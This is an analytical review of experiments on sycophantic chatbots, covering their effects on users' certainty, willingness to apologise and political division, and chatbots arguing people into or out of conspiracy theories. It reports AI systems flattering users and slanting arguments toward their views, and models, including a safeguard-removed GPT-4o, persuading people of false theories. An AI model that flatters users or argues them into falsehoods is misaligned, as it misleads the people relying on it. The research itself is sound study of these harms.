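Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, accepted that the experiments establish a causal link but questioned their method, including the comparison with humans. According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argued that people are probably sycophantic too, so highly rated comments from strangers may be a poor guide to how people respond to each other in real life. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and less useful.

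In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues reply that the right baseline depends on the role a chatbot plays. Because many users treat it as a neutral outsider, the researchers compared it with people who had no stake in the conflict. Paid online raters gave similar results. The researchers leave open whether close friends would agree more or less. The exchange matters for judging how excessive chatbots' agreement is, but it has little bearing on the paper's experiments, which compare one chatbot's effects with another's.

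The three experiments had 2,405 participants. Two of them used four dilemmas in which the forum had condemned the writer but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants imagined being the writer, read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour, and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

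The table gives the difference between people who received agreement and people who received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 (62% higher) | −1.34 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 (43% higher) | −1.04 (21% lower) |
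| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Judging from the margins of error, the effects in the live chat were roughly 0.6 SD for conviction and 0.26 SD for willingness to repair. They are smaller than the effects for imagined conflicts, as one might expect, because someone recalling their own quarrel was there and has probably already decided who was to blame. Someone imagining a stranger's dilemma has little to go on besides the description and the chatbot's reply.

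Neither the tone nor the stated source significantly changed these effects. People trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but the agreeable reply influenced them about as much when they thought it came from an AI.

Participants rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the agreeable chatbot more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. They often called it "objective" or "fair", and Stanford (2026) suggests this was because the replies rarely said outright that the user was right. For example, one user had pretended to be unemployed for two years to test a girlfriend, and the model replied that this seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

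People who considered the adviser more objective also showed larger effects of agreement. Cheng and colleagues see this as a sign that perceived objectivity makes sycophancy more harmful. But they measured perceived objectivity and didn't assign it, so people may instead have considered the adviser objective because its reply convinced them.

### How much of the effect comes from criticism

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the alternative to agreement was disapproval. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the comparison model for the imagined conflicts as one instructed to be critical of the user but polite. The difference between the two groups therefore has two parts:

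agreeable − critical = (agreeable − no chat) + (no chat − critical)

Cheng and colleagues measured only the total difference between the effects of agreeable and disagreeable chatbots. Rathje and colleagues included a control group, which lets us separate the effect of agreement from that of disagreement, at least for politics. Their agreeable and disagreeable chatbots left people 4.96 points apart in extremity, of which 2.68 came from agreement and 2.28 from disagreement.

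The split could be quite different for personal conflicts. In the live chat, users of the critical chatbot rated their own rightness at about 4.2 out of 7 on average, and users of the agreeable chatbot at about 5.2. If people who talked to nobody would have averaged 5.2, the whole difference came from the critical chatbot making its users doubt themselves. If they would have averaged 4.2, it all came from the agreeable chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann make the same criticism, that the experiments don't identify the effect of using AI compared with not using it.

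Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral group because, when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. They designed the agreeable chatbot in the live chat to endorse users' actions as often as leading commercial products do. So if companies made ordinary chatbots as critical as the comparison model, people who consulted them about a quarrel would probably be less sure of themselves and readier to apologise. The experiment doesn't show that today's chatbots leave people worse off than keeping the quarrel to themselves.

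A later set of studies, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral chatbot. It shares some authors with Cheng and colleagues' paper. GPT-4o wrote each neutral reply without instructions about which side to take, and a second request to the model removed any validating language. In the main experiment, 1,364 Americans were assigned either to have no AI conversations or to discuss personal dilemmas with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. The dilemmas involved possibly unwise behaviour, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so unearned agreement could do some damage.

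People who talked to the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their perspective than those who talked to the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who talked to the neutral one. They also didn't rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person (a difference of 0.06 SD). In a separate study of 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the agreeable chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one.

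These results suggest that criticism accounts for much of the gap Cheng and colleagues found. They aren't conclusive, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right. And if people read neutral replies as quiet approval, the neutral chatbot was itself somewhat agreeable, which would shrink the difference between it and the agreeable one. Some evidence also suggests that agreement has effects of its own. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, found that a chatbot made more sycophantic than its default left opposed users further apart than the default did, though not significantly further apart than no chat at all.

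When the comparison is with a neutral chatbot, the evidence that people prefer an agreeable one is also stronger than the evidence that it makes them more certain. When 500 people tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one, compared with the one-third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to choose it than the other chatbots as the one that gave the most useful advice. The harms that appeared over the three weeks were social. The agreeable chatbot's users were less satisfied with their real-world interactions than the neutral chatbot's users, by 0.19 points on a 7-point scale, though they spent no less time with other people.

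### Opposition and changes of mind

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, studied disagreement as a way to open people's minds before a debate. In their experiment, 83 students spent about five minutes discussing with a GPT-3.5 chatbot whether economic growth helps protect the environment. The chatbot opposed whatever the student argued, reinforced it, or gave one argument on each side. The researchers classified each student as for, against or without a clear stance before and after the chat, and counted any change of category as a change of opinion.

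| Chatbot | Students | Changed opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 9 (33%) |
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) |

Strangely, a third of the students changed their stated opinion after talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything they said. The most likely explanation is that many had no settled view on such an abstract question and would have answered differently the second time anyway. A group that didn't chat would have shown how often that happens. If about 30% of students would have changed their answers without a chat, the opposing chatbot changed the answers of roughly another quarter of its users, and the other two chatbots had almost no effect.

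The evidence for even that much is thin. The difference between the opposing and balanced groups is significant by the usual standard (a p-value of about 0.03), but wouldn't be after correcting for three comparisons. The paper's text reports no significant difference between the opposing and reinforcing groups, but its summary table reports one. The counts give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the text is right.

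After the chat, each student debated the same question with a research assistant who followed a script and disagreed with them at first. Students who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement with this opponent in 49% of their turns, compared with 31% for students who had used the opposing one. Song and colleagues think the students picked up the chatbot's manner. If so, an agreeable chatbot might make people more accommodating towards someone who disagrees with them, which is not what people who fear entrenchment would expect. But the analysis treated the 502 turns as independent when they came from only 83 people, so it overstates the certainty of the difference between the groups.

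A much larger experiment found no effect of disagreement on people's own opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans write down their position on a political issue of their choice. Each then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers independently varied whether the chatbot's party matched the participant's and whether it agreed with the participant.

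Kim and colleagues measured the effect on opinion by subtracting each person's position before the chat from their position afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, and counting movement away from neutral as positive. This is better than comparing extremity before and after, because it records a move from 70 to 30 as a large change, while comparing extremity would record no change. None of the other three groups differed significantly from the people whose own side had agreed with them.

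People's views of the two parties changed. People normally expect their own party to agree with them and the other party to disagree, and the largest shifts came when the chatbot did the opposite. After a chatbot from the other party agreed with them, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other was 5.3 points smaller (out of 100) than after agreement from their own side. It was 3.1 points smaller after a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, mainly because they felt cooler towards that party. Agreement and disagreement can therefore affect political division in ways that researchers would not detect by asking only about the issue itself.

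There are several possible reasons why Kim and colleagues found no effect on opinions when Rathje and colleagues did. Kim and colleagues' participants chose issues that mattered to them, and their opinions on those issues may have been harder to change. Their chatbot openly represented a party, so they may have discounted what it said, whereas Rathje and colleagues' participants thought an agreeable chatbot was unbiased. Also, only 1,456 of Kim and colleagues' 1,983 participants passed a check on whether they had perceived the chatbot as intended, and failing to perceive it that way would weaken any effect of agreement.

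### Guessing the purpose and answering straight away

In all these experiments, people report their views to the researchers who have just exposed them to a chatbot. Someone who gives an opinion on gun control, sees a chatbot praise it, and is then asked the same question again may guess what the study is about and give the answer the researchers seem to want. This demand effect would make reported views stronger after agreement and weaker after disagreement, which is the pattern Rathje and colleagues found.

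Kim and colleagues argue that demand effects matter less when every group does the same task, as in their own experiment, because participants can't easily tell which version they are in or what the researchers expect of it. They also cite evidence that effects in survey experiments barely change when researchers reveal the purpose. The risk is greater when one group chats and another only fills in a survey. Rathje and colleagues' conversation about pets was a sensible precaution, but it didn't prepare anyone to answer a question about gun control. Their unprompted group is more reassuring because those people discussed gun control and answered the question again without becoming significantly more extreme.

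Less obvious measures also help to check whether participants are just trying to please the researcher. Cheng and colleagues had participants write to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Writing a convincing apology to please a researcher takes more effort than moving a slider, but nobody sent the letters, and the criticism had already given participants much of the material for an apology.

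The harder problem is that Rathje and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues asked for people's views straight after the conversation, when the chatbot's arguments were still fresh. Kim and colleagues invited their participants back at least four weeks later, to what looked like an unrelated survey, and 1,627 took part. By then, almost all the differences in how people felt about the parties had disappeared. The exception was that people whose own side had disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their party on the issue, by 3.9 points compared with 5.4 at first. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their immediate results as upper bounds on lasting change.

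Their later survey also puts a rough limit on how much agreement affects opinions in the long run. People whose own side had agreed with them and people whose own side had disagreed differed by 0.1 points on the issue, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. The survey would have detected a lasting difference as large as the 5 points that Rathje and colleagues measured within minutes, but it might have missed a difference of 1 or 2 points.

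The short-term effects also cannot be multiplied by the number of conversations, because that would soon put users past the ends of the scale, as it did in the averaging model. The effect must fade between conversations or shrink as views become more extreme, and probably does both. Ibrahim and colleagues found that certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over their three-week study. But their participants chose from 16 topics and the chatbot's history was reset after every session, so no single belief had much chance to build up.

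## Experiments comparing ordinary chatbots with no conversation

Experiments that tell chatbots to agree or disagree show how companies could influence people's views. To measure the effect of existing products, researchers have to compare people who use an unmodified chatbot with people who have no conversation. Few experiments do this. In the most direct one, Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people who lean in opposite directions end up further apart after consulting a chatbot than they would have on their own.

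### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each completed ten tasks chosen at random from a set of 30. Another research team had compiled the tasks, so Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't pick ones that suited a particular result. Some tasks have a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depend on what the person wants, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. Most of the choices could affect a real cash bonus.

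For each task, participants read the description and clicked the option they leaned toward, for example "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". They then either made their final decision right away or first talked to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or a more sycophantic one. Each participant encountered these three conditions in random order across ten tasks. The chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes. Each began with a ready-made message that described the task and stated the person's leaning, and participants edited it in only about 14% of chats.

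Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary chatbot had instructions to hold a friendly conversation about the decision and keep its replies short. The more sycophantic one had the same instructions plus a sentence telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the user's leaning, and it flattered users more than it criticised them in all 30 tasks. But in its average conversation, 38% of the arguments went against the user's leaning. For example, one participant was leaning towards signing up for many dull counting jobs at 25 cents each. The chatbot mentioned the extra earnings but also warned that repetitive work can feel longer than people expect. The participant settled on 10 of a possible 20 jobs.

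### Opposed groups moved closer together

Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices 1.03 SD apart on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 SD, to 0.81 SD, and both sides moved by about the same amount. The amplification factor was therefore about 0.81/1.03, or 0.79.

In the averaging model, a g of 0.79 means that w(1 − r) is 0.21. The chatbot might ignore the user's leaning (r = 0) while users move 21% of the way towards its position, or it might go halfway to meet each user (r = 0.5) while users move 42% of the way. The experiment doesn't show which is right, but r must be below 1 either way.

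The 0.22 SD estimate is probably somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. If nearly everyone follows their initial leaning on such a task, a chatbot that merely confused people would move some of them away from that leaning, which would look like convergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann instead measured how sure people were about the better option on those tasks, and allowed for differences between people and tasks, the convergence was 0.13 SD, which makes g about 0.85.

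The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the effect was at least marginally significant (p < 0.10) in ten of these. Only one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed divergence at that level. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 30 tasks.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between types of task, but this doesn't establish convergence for every type. In tasks with a moral side, such as giving money away, the estimate was 0.07 SD with a standard error of the same size, so the effect could be zero or as large as in other tasks.

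### More sycophancy affected confidence more than choices

The extra instruction had a large effect on the conversations. The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely than the other to raise an argument that favoured the user's leaning, and only 23% of its arguments opposed that leaning. The table compares the effects of each chatbot with having no conversation.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
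|---|---|---|
| Gap between opposed groups' choices | −0.22 SD | −0.03 SD |
| Gap in confidence about which side is right | −0.07 SD | +0.12 SD |
| Certainty about the final choice, tasks with no correct answer | +0.13 SD | +0.20 SD |
| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 SD | −0.10 SD |

Added sycophancy cancelled nearly all the convergence in choices, but it didn't move people further apart. The gap was 0.03 SD smaller than with no chat, with a margin of error from about 0.10 SD smaller to about 0.04 SD larger. The result also counts against the idea that sycophancy backfires because people see through it and reconsider, since the more sycophantic chatbot would then have produced more convergence.

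The more sycophantic chatbot amplified people's certainty that their own side was right, but they made much the same choices as they would have made alone. Participants rated how sure they were that the best choice lay on one side of a dividing line, for instance above $1.50 rather than below. Among people with opposite leanings, those who had talked to that chatbot were further apart on this measure than those who hadn't chatted.

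Some of the added certainty was justified, because people who used the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors in the seven tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot's benefit is doubtful, because it fell to 0.04 SD and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between people and tasks. Yet its users became at least as certain as the ordinary chatbot's users. The other 23 tasks had no correct answer, so the extra certainty there can't be checked.

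### What researchers had predicted

Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. They described the 30 tasks and a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, then asked what it would do. Most respondents (84.7%) correctly expected it to be sycophantic. But when asked to assume that it was, 82.3% predicted that it would push opposed groups further apart, and only 10.0% predicted convergence as large as the 0.13 SD estimate. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones, and computer scientists no better than economists.

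The survey's question about sycophancy came just before its question about divergence, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that this order may have encouraged experts to predict divergence. The experts who went on to make forecasts for individual tasks predicted a small increase, averaging 0.08 SD.

Even among the experts who predicted convergence, nearly three quarters had the wrong reason, because they expected sycophancy to backfire. Only 2.4% of all respondents predicted both that the chatbot would bring people together and that sycophancy would work against this. Expert opinion is therefore weak evidence that sycophantic chatbots polarise their users, at least for decisions of this kind.

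### How an agreeable chatbot can narrow a gap

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the result with a model in which the chatbot has useful information but slants it. The chatbot forms its own estimate of the best answer, s, and then shifts what it tells each user by an amount β in the direction of that user's leaning:

message = s + β for a user leaning up, and s − β for a user leaning down

Users know that chatbots flatter people, so they subtract the slant they expect. They then move a share w of the way towards what is left. Compared with no advice, the gap between the two users changes by

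w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

Sycophancy matters only when it exceeds what users expect. If users expect exactly the slant they get, the first part is zero and the gap shrinks, however sycophantic the chatbot is.

Suppose the users start at +2 and −2, the chatbot's own estimate is 0 and w is 0.2. The table shows the gap between the users after the conversation. Without a conversation, the gap would be 4.

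| | Users who expect a slant of 1 | Users who expect no slant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot (slant of 1) | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| More sycophantic chatbot (slant of 3) | 4.0 | 4.4 |

When both users expect a slant of 1, they can work out the ordinary chatbot's real estimate and move towards it. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the same users subtract too little slant and are left with their own views, which therefore don't change. The gap between the users' views grows only when they expect no slant and get a large one.

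Users who take the ordinary chatbot's replies at face value also converge, though by less. The user at +2 hears +1, which is milder than what they thought. So the convergence in the experiment doesn't by itself show that people correct for flattery, since it would also occur if they believed every reply, provided the replies were less one-sided than the users.

The main evidence that people correct for a chatbot's flattery comes from frequent users. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 SD among people who use AI at least weekly and by 0.10 SD among the rest (p = 0.02). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experience teaches people how much flattery to expect. But the frequent users also found the conversations much more useful, so they may instead have given more weight to what the chatbot said.

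Results from the more sycophantic chatbot can help separate these explanations. In the model, users who discount flattery end up 0.4 points closer together than users who don't, whichever chatbot they talk to. In the experiment, frequent and infrequent users of the more sycophantic chatbot both converged by only 0.03 SD. That fits the simpler explanation, because a chatbot that repeats a user's own view won't change that view, no matter how much the user trusts it.

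A different comparison favours discounting. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.11 SD among people who use AI for personal advice, but widened it by an estimated 0.07 SD among everyone else (p = 0.01 for the difference). People chose their own habits, so neither comparison can show that experience with chatbots is the cause.

### Evidence that information did the work

The evidence for the information explanation is stronger than the evidence for discounting. Choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more checkable facts. In tasks with a correct answer, they converged more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer. These correlations could reflect differences between users, because what a chatbot says depends partly on what the user asks. But Conlon and Schwardmann also rated the chatbots' replies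 to the standard opening messages, which participants did not influence. Choices still converged less in tasks where those replies were more one-sided.

The balance of arguments predicted convergence better than the chatbot's general agreement with the user, and flattery predicted it least. Rathje and colleagues' experiment on facts and validation suggested something similar about political opinions. A compliment probably does less than an argument because it contains no reason to choose $2 over $1.

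Conlon and Schwardmann looked for several other explanations in their data:

- Talking to a chatbot gives people more time to think. But longer chats didn't produce more convergence, and nor did chats in which the chatbot asked more questions.
- Opposing arguments might count for more because users hadn't already thought of them. In fact, an opposing argument had about as much influence as a supporting one, and if anything slightly less.
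- Praise might make criticism easier to accept. Opposing arguments and facts were no more effective in conversations that also contained more support.
- The ordinary chatbot might have seemed critical beside the more sycophantic one. The effect would then have grown as people met both, but the convergence was similar in the first five tasks (0.18 SD) and the last five (0.24 SD).

Most of these checks compare conversations that differed for unknown reasons, so they make the alternatives less likely without eliminating them.

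The chatbot's instructions also mentioned that it was taking part in a research study, which could have made it behave better than usual. When Conlon and Schwardmann removed that sentence and generated new first replies, the share of supporting arguments barely changed (from 64% to 62%).

In the number puzzle described earlier, an ordinary chatbot left people stuck by offering examples that fit their wrong guesses. Accuracy improved here, where participants could give the chatbot the details of a calculation and get a useful answer. Whether an agreeable chatbot helps people may depend a lot on whether it has something to add besides support for their idea.

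### Other models and users' preferences

To check whether their finding about two OpenAI models applied to other products, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages (one for each leaning in each task) to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading consumer models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic one. One-sidedness has shown no significant trend since 2024. The survey covers only the first reply to a question about an economic decision, and a model's tendency to agree can change under pressure or over a long conversation.

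These participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, so this experiment doesn't suggest that users would reward companies for more flattery. Earlier experiments found a preference for agreeable chatbots, but they compared them with critical or neutral ones. People may like the amount of agreement they already get and not want much more.

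### What the decisions leave out

Few of the 30 decisions have much to do with a person's identity. The decision closest to politics was about a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation. Someone who changes their mind about a stock fund doesn't risk falling out with friends or feeling disloyal to a party. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects when the topic touches people's identities.

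The conversations were also short, and each concerned a new problem. Nobody spent weeks with a companion that remembered their earlier worries, so the feedback loop in the amplifier account had no time to develop. The chatbot usually had relevant knowledge about the problem, but it would lack such knowledge about a user's private life. Averages over a general sample would also barely change if a handful of people reacted severely. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about one-off advice on practical decisions but almost none about delusional spirals.

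People do take ordinary chatbots seriously on more personal matters. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter such as their health with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. This suggests w is well above zero outside economics experiments, though people may have followed advice they already agreed with. The figure doesn't show whether the advice moved people with opposite inclinations closer together or further apart.

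### Policy discussions with six chatbots

A larger experiment dealt with political opinions. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had 4,088 Americans rate policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Of the 65 proposals, 29 concerned American policy, such as a wealth tax or ranked-choice voting, and 36 concerned how chatbots should behave. The models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. A randomly chosen quarter of participants, the control group, talked to the chatbot about travel.

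Hewitt and colleagues used deliberative polls as a standard for telling good influence from bad. Organisers of these polls survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefing material, discuss proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Researchers at Stanford had already run such polls on all 65 proposals. If chatbots shift opinion in the same directions as deliberation, that is some reason to think they inform people and don't just manipulate them.

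Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations, both for American policy (p = 0.02) and for chatbot behaviour (p = 0.01). The people who talked about travel showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

The correlation is evidence of a common push, the w·c term in the averaging model. It also appeared within groups defined by party and by initial opinion, as expected if a chatbot gives everyone much the same information. But a common push moves supporters and opponents by the same amount, so it doesn't change the gap between them.

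Changes in the spread of people's answers are more relevant to amplification. In the deliberative polls, the standard deviation fell by 0.13 points. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 points on American policy and 0.10 on chatbot behaviour. The rise was significant when Hewitt and colleagues compared answers before and after, but not when they compared it with the change in the control group (p = 0.07). The comparison with the control group is the better one, so it remains unclear whether the conversations increased the spread.

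The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls. In the chatbot conversations it grew by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.71). Judging from that p-value, the data are compatible with a fall of about 0.1 points, but not with a fall as large as the one in the polls.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, because a chatbot is more likely than a fellow citizen with opposing views to tell people what they want to hear. They didn't test this. The conversations also lasted only ten minutes on average and didn't include the briefing material or the experts, so the effect might have been weaker even without sycophancy.

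### Group gaps and individual spread

Conlon and Schwardmann found that opposed groups moved closer together, while Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions, if anything, became more spread out. Both can be true, because the gap between two groups' averages can shrink while the spread across individuals grows. People can respond differently to the chatbot, although the averaging model treats their responses as identical. For example, one supporter of a congestion charge may remember the chatbot's best argument in favour, while another remembers its warning about low-paid drivers.

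To represent this, add a term e for whatever is particular to each person's response:

b1 = g·b0 + w·c + e

If e averages zero and has no connection with the person's starting view, then

variance after = g² × variance before + variance of individual responses

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The w·c term drops out, as it did for the gap between two users. A g below 1 reduces the first part, but the second part can be larger than that reduction.

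In a hypothetical group of four people, two are at +2 on the congestion charge and two are at −2. In this example, g is 0.9, and each person's own response adds or subtracts 1.5 points.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in favour | +2, +2 | +3.3, +0.3 |
| People against | −2, −2 | −0.3, −3.3 |
| Gap between the groups' averages | 4 | 3.6 |
| Standard deviation across all four | 2 | 2.34 |

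The two groups have moved closer together on average, yet the most committed people are further apart than anyone was before. The chatbot would appear to have moderated opinion if we measured only the gap between the groups, and to have polarised it if we measured only the standard deviation.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much convergence could be hidden in the DeliberationBench data. Suppose the standard deviation of answers rose from 3 points to 3.1. With g at 0.95, individual responses would need a standard deviation of about 1.2. If they followed a bell curve, answers would change by about 1 point on average. The observed averages were 0.94 points for American policy and 1.30 for chatbot behaviour, so mild convergence is quite possible. With g at 0.85, as in the more cautious estimate from the economic decisions, answers would have to change by about 1.5 points on average,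 which is more than they did on either topic. On these assumptions, any convergence on policy was weaker than in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks.

The steady gap between the parties is consistent with a g close to 1, but it doesn't measure g directly. Both parties contain supporters and opponents of most proposals, so supporters and opponents could move closer together while Democrats and Republicans, who may react differently to the same reply, stayed as far apart as before. In Rathje and colleagues' gun control experiment, the unprompted GPT-4o didn't make people significantly more extreme, which is also consistent with a g close to 1 on political questions.

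A g slightly above 1 would also fit. If individual responses didn't vary, a rise in the standard deviation from 3 to 3.1 would mean a g of 1.03, which is mild amplification. The overall spread can't distinguish that from convergence hidden by variation in how individuals responded. Hewitt and colleagues' data could, because the researchers recorded each person's initial opinion and assigned the conversations at random. One could sort people into initial supporters and opponents of each proposal, then compare the final gap between the two groups after a conversation about policy with the gap after a conversation about travel.

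## Persuasion experiments, from single conversations to eight weeks of use

Persuasion experiments test whether chatbots can bring users to a position they didn't already hold, which a chatbot that only mirrored them could never do. Researchers choose a position, instruct the chatbot to argue for it, and measure how far people move. DeliberationBench detected a common push from chatbots that had no such instruction, but persuasion experiments show how strong the push can be when somebody intends it. They also give rough values for the user's weight, w, which researchers have to guess when they study only chatbots' replies.

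### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much of this research builds on an experiment with conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which countered it with evidence tailored to each person. A control group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated. The debunking conversations reduced belief by about 20%. On a scale from 0 to 100, that would take someone from 80 to 64, so a typical believer would become less sure but still lean toward believing the theory.

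In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued a formal warning to readers. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan writes that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a code-merging error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September. Their main analyses now include 2,044 people, compared with 2,190 in the original summary, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. It lasted for two months and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

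Other trials have found similar effects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a regularly updated review in which conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.45 SD on average across nine trials. The effect seems to depend more on the evidence than on who presents it. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the experiment with 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted despite most of the changes. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports a similar test with 955 people. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that the stated source of agreement made little difference to how much it influenced people.

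Most conspiracy theories are false, however, so a chatbot that argues against them has the better evidence. Successful debunking might show only that people respond to good evidence. To find out whether chatbots can also persuade people of false claims, researchers have to make the chatbots argue for such claims.

### Arguing people into false beliefs

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The instructions allowed the chatbot to lie in every experiment except the third.

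The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first experiment, people started at 55 on average, and the two groups ended about 26 points apart. If one chatbot argued for a rating of 100 and the other for 0, users moved about a quarter of the way towards their chatbot's position, which makes w about 0.26. That is close to the 20% Burn-Murdoch assumed in his Financial Times analysis. But 0.26 is probably too high for everyday conversations, because these chatbots were trying to persuade people who had no firm view.

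The experiments had no control group that skipped the chat. Comparing the two groups doesn't require one, because people were randomly assigned to the side they heard. But the separate figure for each side measures the chat's effect only if beliefs would otherwise have stayed the same. Costello and colleagues justify this assumption with earlier work, in which people who talked to a chatbot about an unrelated subject barely changed their beliefs.

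A rise of 13.6 points is 1.19 SD, which seems far larger than the pooled 0.45 SD for debunking. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of participants. They all started out unsure, so their first answers had an SD of only about 11 points. On a question with an SD of 25 points, the same rise would be 0.54 SD.

Users thought the chatbot promoting the theory was more collaborative than the debunking one and told them more that was new to them. They judged the two about equally unbiased. Their impressions were a poor guide to how slanted the chatbot was, as in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, where people saw agreeable chatbots as fair.

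Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but made little difference to how well it debunked them. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it. Its arguments were also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory.

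But even in the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points. A chatbot can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, as Chandra and colleagues' Bayesian model predicted. These conversations suggest that this happens with real people, but they don't establish it, because Costello's team didn't assign the level of accuracy within that experiment.

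GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from the other recent models. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in it fell by 14 points. A chatbot's ability to spread false beliefs therefore depends on the developer's choices as well as the model's skill.

The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the chatbot's false claims and lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, and someone who has held a belief for months and told friends about it might be much harder to persuade.

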